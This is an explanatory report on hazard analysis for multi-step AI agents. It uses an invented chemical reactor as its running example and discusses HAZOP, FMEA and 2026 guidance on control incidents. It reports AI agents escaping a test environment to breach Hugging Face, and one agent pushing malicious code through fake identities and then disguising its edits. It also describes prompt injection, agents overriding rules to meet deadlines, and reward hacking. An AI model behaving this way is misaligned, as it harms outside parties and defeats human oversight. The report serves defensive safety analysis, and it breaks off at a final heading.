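# Hazard analysis for AI agents that act over several steps

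## AI agents, process safety and cyber security

Hazard analysis means working out in advance how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it. Chemical engineers and aircraft designers have done it for decades, and security specialists have their own version for computer networks. More recently, people have begun to apply these methods to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by repeatedly planning, acting through tools and reading the results. Companies already use agents to write software and deal with customers, and some engineers expect agents to eventually run industrial equipment.

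### The agent loop

A chatbot that answers one question only produces text, and the person who asked decides what to do with it.

An agent starts with a goal, such as "keep this server running", and works towards it in a loop. The model at its centre, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, produces a plan, or at least a next step. It then issues a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out, such as running a search, sending an email or changing a setting. The result comes back, usually as text, and the model processes it along with everything that came before and produces a new plan. The loop runs until the agent reaches the goal, gives up or hits a limit that somebody set. The whole sequence of actions and observations in one task is called the agent's trajectory.

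*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines agents in much the same way, as systems that interact with an environment, receive information and act on their own to pursue a specified goal. Such a system usually has a model at its core plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools. The guidance uses the term "SI agents", for super intelligence, instead of the more common "AI agents". ExecutiveGov reports in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* that a recent executive order directs US agencies to use the new term in official communications.

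The loop matters for safety partly because actions change things. In guidance on agents written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, says that generative AI typically makes text or images for a person to use or act on, whereas an agent can act without that person. If a chatbot gives bad advice about a valve, someone still has to turn the valve. If an agent opens the valve itself, correcting its answer afterwards doesn't close it.

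Later steps also build on earlier ones. A wrong reading at step three becomes a premise at step four, and by step ten the plan may no longer show that the reading was ever in doubt. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which several agents share a job and a small flaw in the coordinating software makes them hand ambiguous subtasks back and forth. The traffic strains the system until parts of it fail. Some agents then make up results, which later agents accept as true. This kind of failure requires only a component that accepts its input without checking it.

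Engineers can list what a conventional controller might do by reading its logic line by line, but an agent generates its sequence of steps while it runs. The same guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they force reboots. The agent could have permission for every action involved. An analyst therefore has to ask which sequences of steps the agent's tools and permissions allow.

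The amount of work that an agent can do between human checks is growing quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that their progress is becoming harder to measure. One of METR's measures is the 50% time horizon, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes as the time that humans need for software tasks that an AI solves half the time. A horizon of ten hours would mean that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take people ten hours, not that it runs for ten hours.

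METR plots models' time horizons against their release dates to estimate how fast the horizon doubles. This doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves to errors in the human task times. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) propagated the uncertainty in the human times through METR's analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

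OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish real research tasks unaided. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied a lot with the kind of work, and was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

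None of these numbers measures how the other tasks ended, because an agent that stops and asks for help scores zero, the same as one that deletes the database.

### Three disciplines and their questions

Process safety engineers ask how a plant stays safe when something in it fails. The field took its modern shape after a run of chemical disasters. At Flixborough in England in 1974, a temporary pipe fitted to bypass a faulty reactor ruptured, causing an explosion that killed 28 people. At Bhopal in India in 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate and set off a runaway reaction, releasing gas that killed thousands. The company had switched off the tank's refrigeration months before, and the flare that should have burned off escaping gas was out of service. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded its Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985.

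Engineers learned from such cases to assume that everything fails eventually, including the people and the safeguards. They typically produce a table of scenarios. Each row lists a cause, the consequence it could lead to, the safeguards in between, and whatever the team thinks is still missing.

Cyber security specialists ask how an adversary could get into a system and do harm. The question became urgent in the 1960s, when users with different security clearances began to share one computer. A US Defense Department task force led by Willis Ware described the problem in a 1970 report. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet. The first computer emergency response team opened at Carnegie Mellon University soon afterwards.

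An attacker can make two safeguards fail at the same time, even if they would rarely do so by chance. Cyber security specialists produce a threat model, which describes who might attack, by which paths and through which weaknesses, and the controls that block each path.

AI safety researchers ask whether a model behaves as its developers intended. The worry that a machine might efficiently pursue the wrong purpose goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. Many people date the practical research programme to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016. Researchers typically produce evaluations, in which they put a model through many test cases and report how often it deceives, breaks a rule or helps with something dangerous.

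People use the word "safety" differently even within this field. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report that some people use it to mean preventing accidents and others to mean alignment, the effort to steer AI systems toward particular goals and values. They themselves prefer a broader meaning, the absence of harm to people or the environment from what a system does, and they distinguish it from security, which they say concerns intentional misuse.

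People disagree about how different the disciplines are. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, arguing that AI systems run on software, hardware and networks like other IT. The argument has merit, and the approach lets organisations immediately use tested practices such as access control. But their guidance also covers agents that find loopholes in their goals or misread an instruction, which can happen without an attacker.

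*Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) describes the same boundaries from a process engineer's perspective. The essay draws on more than 45 years in industrial automation and contains no data. Koelemij argues that AI safety is about making the actor trustworthy, while process safety is about keeping the plant safe when the actor isn't. The contrast is useful but a little unfair to AI safety, because some guidance for AI developers also plans for agents that misbehave. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA advises developers to expect, when designing controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

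### An agent in charge of a reactor

An invented chemical plant illustrates the differences. It has one small reactor, a stirred tank in which two substances react and give off heat. Operators load the tank with one substance, and a pump slowly adds the other. Cooling water flows through a jacket around the tank and carries the heat away.

An AI agent schedules the batches. It reads the sensors for temperature, pressure, feed flow and cooling flow, as well as maintenance messages that technicians and outside contractors write in ordinary language. It can change the feed rate and the cooling flow, and postpone maintenance. Nobody approves its individual changes. A separate shutdown system, with its own temperature sensor, stops the feed and starts emergency cooling if the tank gets too hot. The agent cannot command that system or change its settings.

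The loss to prevent is an explosion from a runaway reaction. A reaction runs away because heat production and heat removal respond differently to temperature. For a simple reaction, the heat produced per second is

$$q_{\text{produced}} = (-\Delta H)\,V\,c\,k_0\,e^{-E/RT}$$

Here $-\Delta H$ is the heat released per mole, $V$ the volume of liquid, $c$ the concentration of the substance that reacts, $k_0$ and $E$ constants of the reaction, $R$ the gas constant and $T$ the absolute temperature. The heat that the jacket removes per second is

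$$q_{\text{removed}} = U A\,(T - T_{\text{water}})$$

where $U$ measures how easily heat passes through the wall and $A$ is the wall's area. Production grows roughly exponentially with temperature, and removal grows along a straight line.

A common rule of thumb is that a reaction's rate roughly doubles for every 10 °C rise in temperature. Suppose the tank is at 60 °C, the cooling water is at 20 °C, and the cooling removes heat just as fast as the reaction produces it. If the tank warms to 80 °C with the same concentration, heat production quadruples. The temperature difference that drives the cooling rises only from 40 to 60 degrees, so heat removal increases by half. The tank gets hotter, the reaction speeds up again, and the pressure climbs until the vessel vents or bursts.

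Too much cooling can also be dangerous. In a cold tank, the reaction slows while the feed keeps arriving, so unreacted material builds up. When the tank warms again, all of it can react at once.

Suppose the agent's goal is to finish three batches by Friday. It reads a message that the cooling pump needs a new seal, a two-hour job, and postpones the work to Saturday. The next temperature reading is normal, so it raises the feed a little to make up time. The following reading is slightly high, so it increases the cooling flow. A sensible operator might take any one of these steps on an ordinary day. But by Thursday the plant is running with a faster feed and a worn pump, and the plan for the third batch is based on both.

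A process safety engineer looking at this plant would first ask what happens if the pump stops. A security specialist would ask who can send maintenance messages and whether someone could use one to plant an instruction. An AI safety researcher would test whether the model reduces the safety margin when a deadline is close. All three are examining ways the same explosion could happen. As Koelemij argues, a runaway reaction can escalate along the same path whether it begins with an operator, a software defect, a compromised optimiser or an autonomous AI, because the chemistry depends only on the physical state of the tank.

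### What a hazard analysis produces

The analysis starts from the losses, which are outcomes that the people affected regard as unacceptable, and works back to the hazards. The disciplines define "hazard" differently, but for agents it can be defined as a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions. For each hazard, the analysts look for causes, then for existing safeguards, and then write requirements that somebody can implement and check. One line of such an analysis for the reactor might read as follows.

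| Part of the analysis | Reactor example |
|---|---|
| Loss | An explosion injures people and destroys the plant |
| Hazard | The reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it |
| Cause | The agent raises the feed while a worn pump delivers too little water |
| Safeguard | The separate shutdown system stops the feed at a fixed temperature |
| Requirement | Software outside the agent refuses any increase in feed unless the measured cooling flow is above a set minimum |

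*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies a chain like this to real software, an AI tool that helps engineers write hazard analyses. It uses STPA, a method that looks for commands that lead to hazards. The problems found included a call to the language model that left no log entry and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. Each hazard led to a constraint, and the whole chain produced 29 principles, each enforced at a specific place in the code. This makes the result usable, because a reviewer can check the code. The paper doesn't show that the list is complete, and the tool's developers did the analysis themselves.

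Hazard analysis differs from capability testing, although both end up in safety reports. A capability test gives a model tasks and counts successes, and the score applies to that model on those tasks. A hazard analysis covers the pump, the permissions, the maintenance calendar and the night shift. If the reactor's agent could only send recommendations to an operator, the model would have the same time horizon, but its authority, meaning what it may and can change, would be far smaller, and most rows of the analysis would look different. Koelemij describes the difference as one between an unsafe answer and an unsafe process condition. François and colleagues, writing from the AI side, similarly argue that nobody can assure the safety of an AI system without considering its intended use.

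Hazard analysis and testing are both needed. An analyst who writes "the agent misreads a maintenance message" as a cause will want to know how often that happens, and only tests can measure it. However, ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Tests also cover only the situations that somebody thought to set up and had time to run. An analyst can examine what follows if the agent raises the feed when the pump has partly failed, even if no test has produced that combination.

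## What counts as a hazard, a threat or a control incident

Chemical engineers and system safety specialists use the word "hazard" differently. In a list of the reactor plant's hazards, a chemical engineer would start with the heat that the reaction can release and the quantity of material in the tank. A system safety specialist would write "the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it". Security specialists and government agencies have added further terms that are easy to confuse with "hazard".

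### Two meanings of "hazard"

In process safety, a hazard is a source of potential harm, typically a property of a substance or a store of energy. The hazard in a chemical reactor is present even when the reactor is running normally. Its owners can reduce the hazard by using a smaller tank or a milder reaction. Cooling water and shutdown systems control the hazard without reducing it.

In system-theoretic analysis, the approach behind STPA that the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. A system can enter and leave such a state. The worst-case conditions are outside the system, where its designers can't control them. A tank that produces more heat than its cooling jacket removes might do no damage on a cold night with nobody nearby. This state is still a hazard, because analysts must assume that a heatwave has warmed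 the cooling water and a crew is working beside the tank.

Both meanings of "hazard" are useful for agents. An analyst who thinks like a process engineer asks how much harm is within the agent's reach. An office agent's password to the payment system is a bit like a tank, in that it is a source of potential harm even while the agent behaves perfectly. A lower payment limit reduces that potential harm. An analyst who thinks in terms of system states looks at what a trajectory can lead to, such as a fast feed combined with a worn pump. No inventory of the plant's contents would include that combination, so the system-theoretic meaning is the better default for agents.

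The OECD uses "hazard" in a third sense. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, explains that the OECD separates AI incidents, which involve actual harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Under that usage, the agent's decision to postpone the pump repair could itself be a hazard. Comparing an OECD list of hazards with an engineer's list therefore means comparing events with substances or states.

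### Failure, vulnerability, threat and risk

| Term | Meaning | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A part stops doing what its job requires | The pump's seal gives way and the cooling flow drops |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that someone could exploit | The agent acts on free text that outside contractors can write |
| Threat | A person or group, or an event they cause, that could exploit a weakness to do harm | A dismissed contractor whose login still works |
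| Risk | The likelihood of a loss combined with its severity | The yearly chance of an explosion, together with the number of people it would kill |

The terms people most often confuse are failure and hazard. If the pump breaks while the tank is empty, the plant has a failure but no hazardous state. A hazardous state can also arise without a failure. Suppose the agent turns up the cooling to stay well clear of the temperature limit and keeps the feed running. Unreacted material builds up in the overcooled tank, which is hazardous, even though the pump, valves and sensors all work and the agent stays within its permissions. An analyst who looked only for broken parts would miss this.

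It is fair to call the agent the part that failed if someone wrote down what it had to do. An engineer can say when a valve has failed because the valve has a specification. But an instruction like "finish three batches by Friday" leaves most of the requirements unstated, and people will disagree afterwards about whether the agent broke one.

An attack requires both a vulnerability and a threat. The dismissed contractor can do little if the agent ignores free text, and the free text is safe from sabotage if everyone who can write it means well. A well-meaning technician can still cause an accident by writing something misleading. Some security standards also use "threat" for storms and honest mistakes, which requires another word for a person who intends harm.

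Risk is the only one of these terms that needs numbers, or at least a ranking. Suppose an explosion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill four people. The expected toll is 0.0004 deaths a year. Cancelling the contractor's login lowers the likelihood but not the severity, while using a smaller tank mainly lowers the severity. Both change the risk without changing the system-theoretic hazard, which is still the state "more heat produced than removed".

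### The agencies' definition of a control incident

These older terms don't distinguish cases where an agent oversteps its task without being told to. NIST, NSA and CISA call such a case a control incident in the key practices they published on October 16, 2026. According to National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. These limits can be explicit or implicit. A near-miss is an event that didn't become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

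The definition doesn't require harm. If the reactor's agent finds a way into the shutdown system and changes its trip temperature, that is a control incident even if the tank stays at 60 °C all week. If a permission check stops the attempt, it is probably a near miss. In process safety, "near miss" generally means an event that could have hurt someone but didn't, so an engineer would call both events near misses. The two meanings can cause confusion when organisations share reports.

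The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. The two can overlap, for example when an agent breaks into another company's computers. Control incidents can also happen outside computing. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators, the devices that move valves and motors. The reactor's agent would fit that last example.

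The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Before a run, operators should limit the agent's access to what the task needs, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk. During the run, operators should monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, and place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its bounds. If something goes wrong, they should stop the affected runs and preserve the evidence, including actions that the controls blocked. Before a restart, they should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. They should also notify the people whose systems the agent compromised.

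According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA says the practices are aimed particularly at unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards. They "may also apply" to those who deploy agents, so a chemical company that bought a finished agent would be at the edge of the intended audience.

### Why an injected instruction counts as an instruction

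An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. An agent that obeys such text therefore acts on instructions in the agencies' sense, even though its operator never wanted the result. The same is true of a model with a deliberately hidden backdoor. National Law Review summarizes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

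NIST divides AI incidents into two categories in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for a NIST workshop in May. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection and model theft. The second covers harm from misuse or malfunction, including invented facts and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score by a route its developers didn't intend. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a separate part of its incident guidance for each category, and that it planned another document for highly capable agents that act outside their intended task.

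The split matters in practice because the repairs differ. If a person planted the text, responders can find the source, block it and warn others who might read it. If nobody directed the action, there may be no one to block. The cause may be in the model's training, in which case every copy could do the same. The agencies therefore advise operators to investigate similar agents. When an incident happens during training, they also want the recovery to avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect next time.

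### Three ways to raise the feed

Suppose the reactor's operators give the agent a standing rule not to increase the feed until a technician has replaced the seal on the cooling pump, but the agent increases it anyway. This could happen for three different reasons.

In the first, a technician writes "seal replaced, back in service" about a different pump, and the agent takes the message to be about this one. Nobody directed the increase, and it broke an explicit rule. If the increase was significant, the event is a control incident, even though most people would call it an honest mistake, because the definition doesn't depend on what the agent understood. But if the operator's instruction, "replace the seal, then raise the feed", was ambiguous because it didn't name a pump, the operator could be said to have directed the increase, and the investigators would have to decide which readings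 were reasonable.

In the second story, the dismissed contractor posts a message telling the agent that the rule no longer applies and that it should raise the feed at once. The agent obeys, which makes this an instructed action and a cybersecurity incident. But the contractor could also post a lie, "seal replaced", without any instruction, and the agent would decide on its own to raise the feed. Whether an adversary "directed" the increase is then debatable. Calling it an attack seems more sensible, because the fix is the same as for the planted instruction. The wording also handles harmless outsiders awkwardly. A technician who leaves a note telling the night shift to ignore a faulty alarm is neither the operator nor an adversary, so an agent that follows the note counts as acting without instruction.

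In the third story, the agent reads everything correctly and raises the feed because it would otherwise miss Friday's deadline. The definition fits this case best. Eurasia Review describes it as an approved objective pursued by an unapproved route, and the security writer Bruce Schneier calls it "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Real systems behaved this way in two episodes in July 2026.

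### The Hugging Face episode

On July 16 Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into some of its systems. The company didn't yet know which model was responsible. On July 21 OpenAI said that the agents were its own (Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

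OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with some safeguards turned off. The models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain information that would help them pass the test. OpenAI says in its technical report that these actions were an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. An internal research model was responsible for much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

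Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that OpenAI, the operator, had prompted the models to pursue "advanced exploitation" and develop "complex attack paths". OpenAI wanted the models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, so "uninstructed" has to apply to the particular action and its target, not only to the kind of action. Otherwise, an operator who told an agent to hack a practice network would count as having instructed every hack that followed.

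### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident a few days later. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, its staff gave seven models a hacking challenge on two simulated networks. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, across 10 of the 122 runs. Some of these actions were aimed at real people.

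In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The results varied a lot between models. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%, went out of bounds, with 17 out-of-bounds actions in total. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs went out of bounds, with two such actions, and none of the other five models' 44 runs did.

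These percentages don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately opened the internet to the agents and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable by the intended route, but agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent.

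AISI also says that it hadn't told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, and the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the technical report to the same effect. The word "implicit" in the agencies' definition matters here, because it would be strange to conclude that the agent had stayed within its limits just because nobody had told it not to trick strangers into running malicious code. Implicit limits are still a weak point, because reasonable investigators can disagree about which limits the operator implied.

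The case also mixes at least two of the reactor stories. Willison (2026), in a post about this second incident, reproduces a diagram in which AISI says the agent appeared to mistake the outside project for part of its task, which sounds like a misreading. But when someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. That is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake, and might fit better with a model that treated the whole thing as a fictional exercise. AISI says its evidence on this is mixed, and that it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

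Willison thinks the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters. AISI hadn't anticipated their extent or severity. Both views are reasonable. An analyst who had listed "the agent contacts people outside the test" as a hazard beforehand would have had a reason to restrict the network, whether or not they expected it to happen.

### When nobody knows who directed the agent

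Critics from the security industry object that the agencies' distinction is hard to use during an incident. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, a news article in Arabic, reports a BeyondTrust specialist's argument that the agent's intent is often unknown when the incident happens, while the investigator does have an identity, its permissions and a log of actions. The specialist concludes that the first question should be whose credentials the agent used. BeyondTrust sells identity security, so it has an interest in that answer, but the advice is still good for the first hour of an incident.

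The agencies' test depends on who directed the action, not on what the agent intended. But who directed it can be just as hard to find out, because planted text could be anywhere in the hundreds of pages that an agent reads during a task. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from the May workshop that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened. Eurasia Review points out that asking the agent doesn't settle the matter, since its explanation is only more output, and recommends that incident records keep observed behaviour separate from theories about intent.

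For at least five days, Hugging Face had evidence of a break-in but could not tell whether it came from a criminal's agent or a test gone wrong. Its co-founder Clement Delangue said the company had suspected an agent from a leading AI lab because of its sophistication (Gokmen, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*). The suspicion was correct, but only OpenAI had the records to confirm it.

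Investigators can apply the test later if the logs contain everything the agent read, because they can then search the logs for planted instructions. They can rarely do this before they have to decide what to shut down.

### People outside the definition

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, raises a different objection. According to the article, four leading labs disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the practices' main audience.

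The complaint is a little overstated, because the agencies do tell labs to notify outsiders whose systems the labs' agents compromised. But the notice can arrive late. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so a victim notified after four months may have no logs left to examine.

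TechRadar also objects that the definition leaves out agents under attack. The omission is deliberate, because NIST plans to cover attacks on AI in its updated cybersecurity guidance. Until that guidance appears, a company whose agent obeys instructions planted by an attacker has to rely on procedures written for ordinary software. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that existing incident frameworks don't adequately address "unobservable decision rationales", the problem such a company would face.

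One of TechRadar's examples is hard to place anywhere in the scheme. In some of Anthropic's tests, the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet. If an operator asks a model to attack a real network and wrongly says that the network is imaginary, the attack still harms the network's owners, but it is hard to call it uninstructed.

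### Classifying by cause or by consequence

Before anything has happened, analysts should start from consequences, because the losses that people want to prevent at the reactor are few and stay the same from year to year, while every new model adds to the long list of causes. A safeguard close to the loss also works for causes that nobody thought of. All three stories about the feed end with more heat than a worn pump can handle, and the minimum-flow requirement from the reactor analysis prevents that outcome in each case.

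But actual harm is a poor way to sort incidents after the event. AISI's case would rank near the bottom by damage done, although it may be among the most informative published. A broader definition of consequences, one that includes potential harm, helps. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an AI adequately, with unintended and "potentially catastrophic" consequences. AISI similarly assessed each of its 19 actions for its potential to cause real-world harm. For the reactor, this means recording the hazardous state that the plant reached, or nearly reached, even when the shutdown system worked.

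The record still has to include the cause, because the cause determines the lasting repair. For the misread message, the repair is a separate status field for each pump. For the contractor's message, it is cancelling the login and searching for anything else the contractor wrote. The agent that put Friday's deadline ahead of the rule needs tighter limits on its authority, and its developer needs to be told. The cause also affects how often the event will recur, since a contractor who isn't caught can deliberately try again.

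It is therefore best to classify an incident by hazard first and add the cause when the evidence allows. Until then, the cause can be listed as "unknown". Hugging Face could have written most of such a record on July 16 and added the cause five days later.

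## Examining an agent's steps for deviations and failures

Once analysts have listed the hazards, they need a systematic way to look for causes, and process safety engineers often use one of two methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team asks how each part of a process could depart from what its designers intended. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team asks how each component could fail and what would happen next. Both methods start from a description of the system's steps or parts, which is awkward for an agent that decides on its steps while it runs.

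### How a HAZOP works

Engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed HAZOP in the 1960s. In 1963, three people met three days a week for four months to go through the design of a new phenol plant, and gradually settled on asking about deviations, or departures from the designers' intent.

The team divides the plant into nodes, such as a pipe or a vessel, each small enough that someone can state what it is for. The intent of one node might be "the pump delivers 100 litres of cooling water a minute to the jacket". The team then applies guide words to that intent. "No", "more", "less" and "reverse" give no flow, too much flow, too little flow and backward flow. For "other than", the team asks what happens if the pipe contains something that isn't water. For operations that depend on timing, teams add "early" and "late". If a deviation could really happen, the team records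 its causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and decides whether the plant needs more safeguards.

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 8 HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommends a team of about five to eight people, including some who will run the plant, with an independent chair. The team's main job is to find problems, and difficult solutions can wait until later. The guidelines also advise recording safeguards even when no action is necessary, so that nobody later removes one without knowing why it was there. This seems especially useful for agents, because a check that looks redundant is tempting to delete when a better model becomes available.

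The guidelines include a worked example from a fictional refinery that recovers kerosene. Under "high pressure", the HAZOP team considers a loss of cooling water to a condenser. A vent would relieve the pressure, but the team still recommends an alarm that shuts off the furnace gas, and it asks whether the refinery needs a backup water supply. A different, more detailed kind of analysis later shows that rearranging the water lines and adding a temperature sensor at the vent is enough.

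HAZOP teams also define "hazard" in their own way, as a deviation that could cause damage, injury or another loss. In the worksheet below, the hazard is still the system state in which the reaction produces more heat than the cooling removes, and the deviations are ways of reaching that state.

### Three worksheet rows for the reactor agent

A team can treat each of the reactor agent's activities, such as reading a sensor or changing the feed, as a node.

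| Node and intent | Guide word and deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the feed: keep it within what the cooling can handle | More: the agent sets the feed too high | The agent is making up time before Friday's deadline | The reaction produces more heat than the jacket removes | The separate shutdown system stops the feed | Software outside the agent limits the feed according to the measured cooling flow |
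| Read the cooling flow: get the present value | Late: the value is 20 minutes old | The agent reuses a number from earlier in its trajectory | The agent raises the feed although the pump has since weakened | The shutdown system, which has its own temperature sensor | The software takes a fresh flow reading before it accepts any increase in feed |
| Raise the cooling, then the feed: have the extra water flowing before the extra heat arrives | Early: the feed increase comes first | The cooling command returns "accepted" before the valve has moved | The tank heats up until the cooling catches up | The shutdown system | The software holds the feed command until the measured flow has risen |

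The second row is about information, which a team used to pipes and valves could easily overlook. The stale number was correct when the agent read it, and the sensor still works. But suppose the pump has since slowed, so the water spends longer in the jacket and averages 30 °C instead of 20 °C. With the tank at 60 °C, the temperature difference that drives the cooling has fallen from 40 to 30 degrees, so the jacket removes a quarter less heat just as the agent is about to add more.

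The third row covers steps taken in the wrong order. An agent might get the order right a hundred times and then reverse it because a tool returned a misleading reply. The hazards in both rows can arise without a broken part, and other methods treat such hazards more directly.

All three rows rely on the shutdown system, so the team should examine it closely. The New South Wales Department of Planning warns that in computerised plants, the failure of a single input/output card can disable several control and information channels. If the shutdown sensor shares a card with the agent's sensors, the plant could lose both at once. The department suggests a separate HAZOP for complex control systems. After such a study, a plant might install two independent systems or hardwire its most important circuits.

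### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA team starts from the parts, lists the ways each one can fail, known as failure modes, and works out the effect of each. The cooling-flow sensor, for example, could stick at its last value, read too high or too low, or send nothing. If it sticks, the software that limits the feed will work as designed but use the wrong flow reading.

Since an FMEA can easily run to hundreds of rows, teams usually score them. They rate severity ($S$), likelihood of occurrence ($O$) and difficulty of detection ($D$), each from 1 to 10, and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number:

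$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

A detection rating of 10 means nobody would notice the problem in time. A team might rate the stuck sensor 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 7 for detection, which multiply to 189.

FMEA has limits that matter for agents. The New South Wales Department of Planning says it is good at finding single failures but not combinations of failures that lead to accidents. It also doesn't usually consider human operators specifically, so a team that follows the usual format could analyse every valve but leave out the person or agent that operates it.

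The detection rating is also hard to use. A stopped pump can trigger an alarm, but an agent that has misread a message may finish its work and write a tidy report. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a test suite for systems of several language-model agents, reports that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal. If most of an agent's failures should be rated 9 or 10 for detection, the rating does little to distinguish them.

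### Why multiplying the ranks goes wrong

Suppose one failure at the reactor has ratings of 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 5 for detection. Another has 5, 5 and 2. Then

$$10 \times 1 \times 5 = 50 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5 \times 5 \times 2 = 50.$$

The first failure could be an explosion that kills people and the second an occasional spoiled batch, but the team would give them equal priority.

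Wheeler (2011) points out in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores. For instance, fifteen combinations score 360. Under the car industry's criteria, one of them describes a safety failure that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, though engineers have a fairly good chance of catching it during design. Another describes an equally common flaw in fit and finish that nobody can catch during design.

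The underlying mistake is to treat ranks as quantities. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Moving a failure from 1 to 2 on the occurrence scale doubles its score, even if the failure has become ten times as frequent. Multiplying the yearly chance of an explosion by the number of deaths, as in the earlier risk calculation, is valid because a chance of 2 in 10,000 is twice a chance of 1 in 10,000. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* also calls the method "seriously flawed" on technical grounds.

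Wheeler proposes writing the ratings side by side, severity first, on scales of 1 to 5. The explosion might become 513 and the spoiled batch 331, so the explosion ranks first. A reader objected that on a longer scale this would put 811 above 799, ranking a rare, easily detected failure above a slightly less severe one that happens constantly and that nobody can detect. The objection is right, so a team that ranks this way should still read past the top of the list. But for a plant that can explode, giving severity too much weight is the safer error. The rows of an FMEA are useful even without the score. Even Wheeler, who never uses FMEAs, concedes that doing one before production starts can help a team see what it has overlooked.

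### FMEA on an auditing agent

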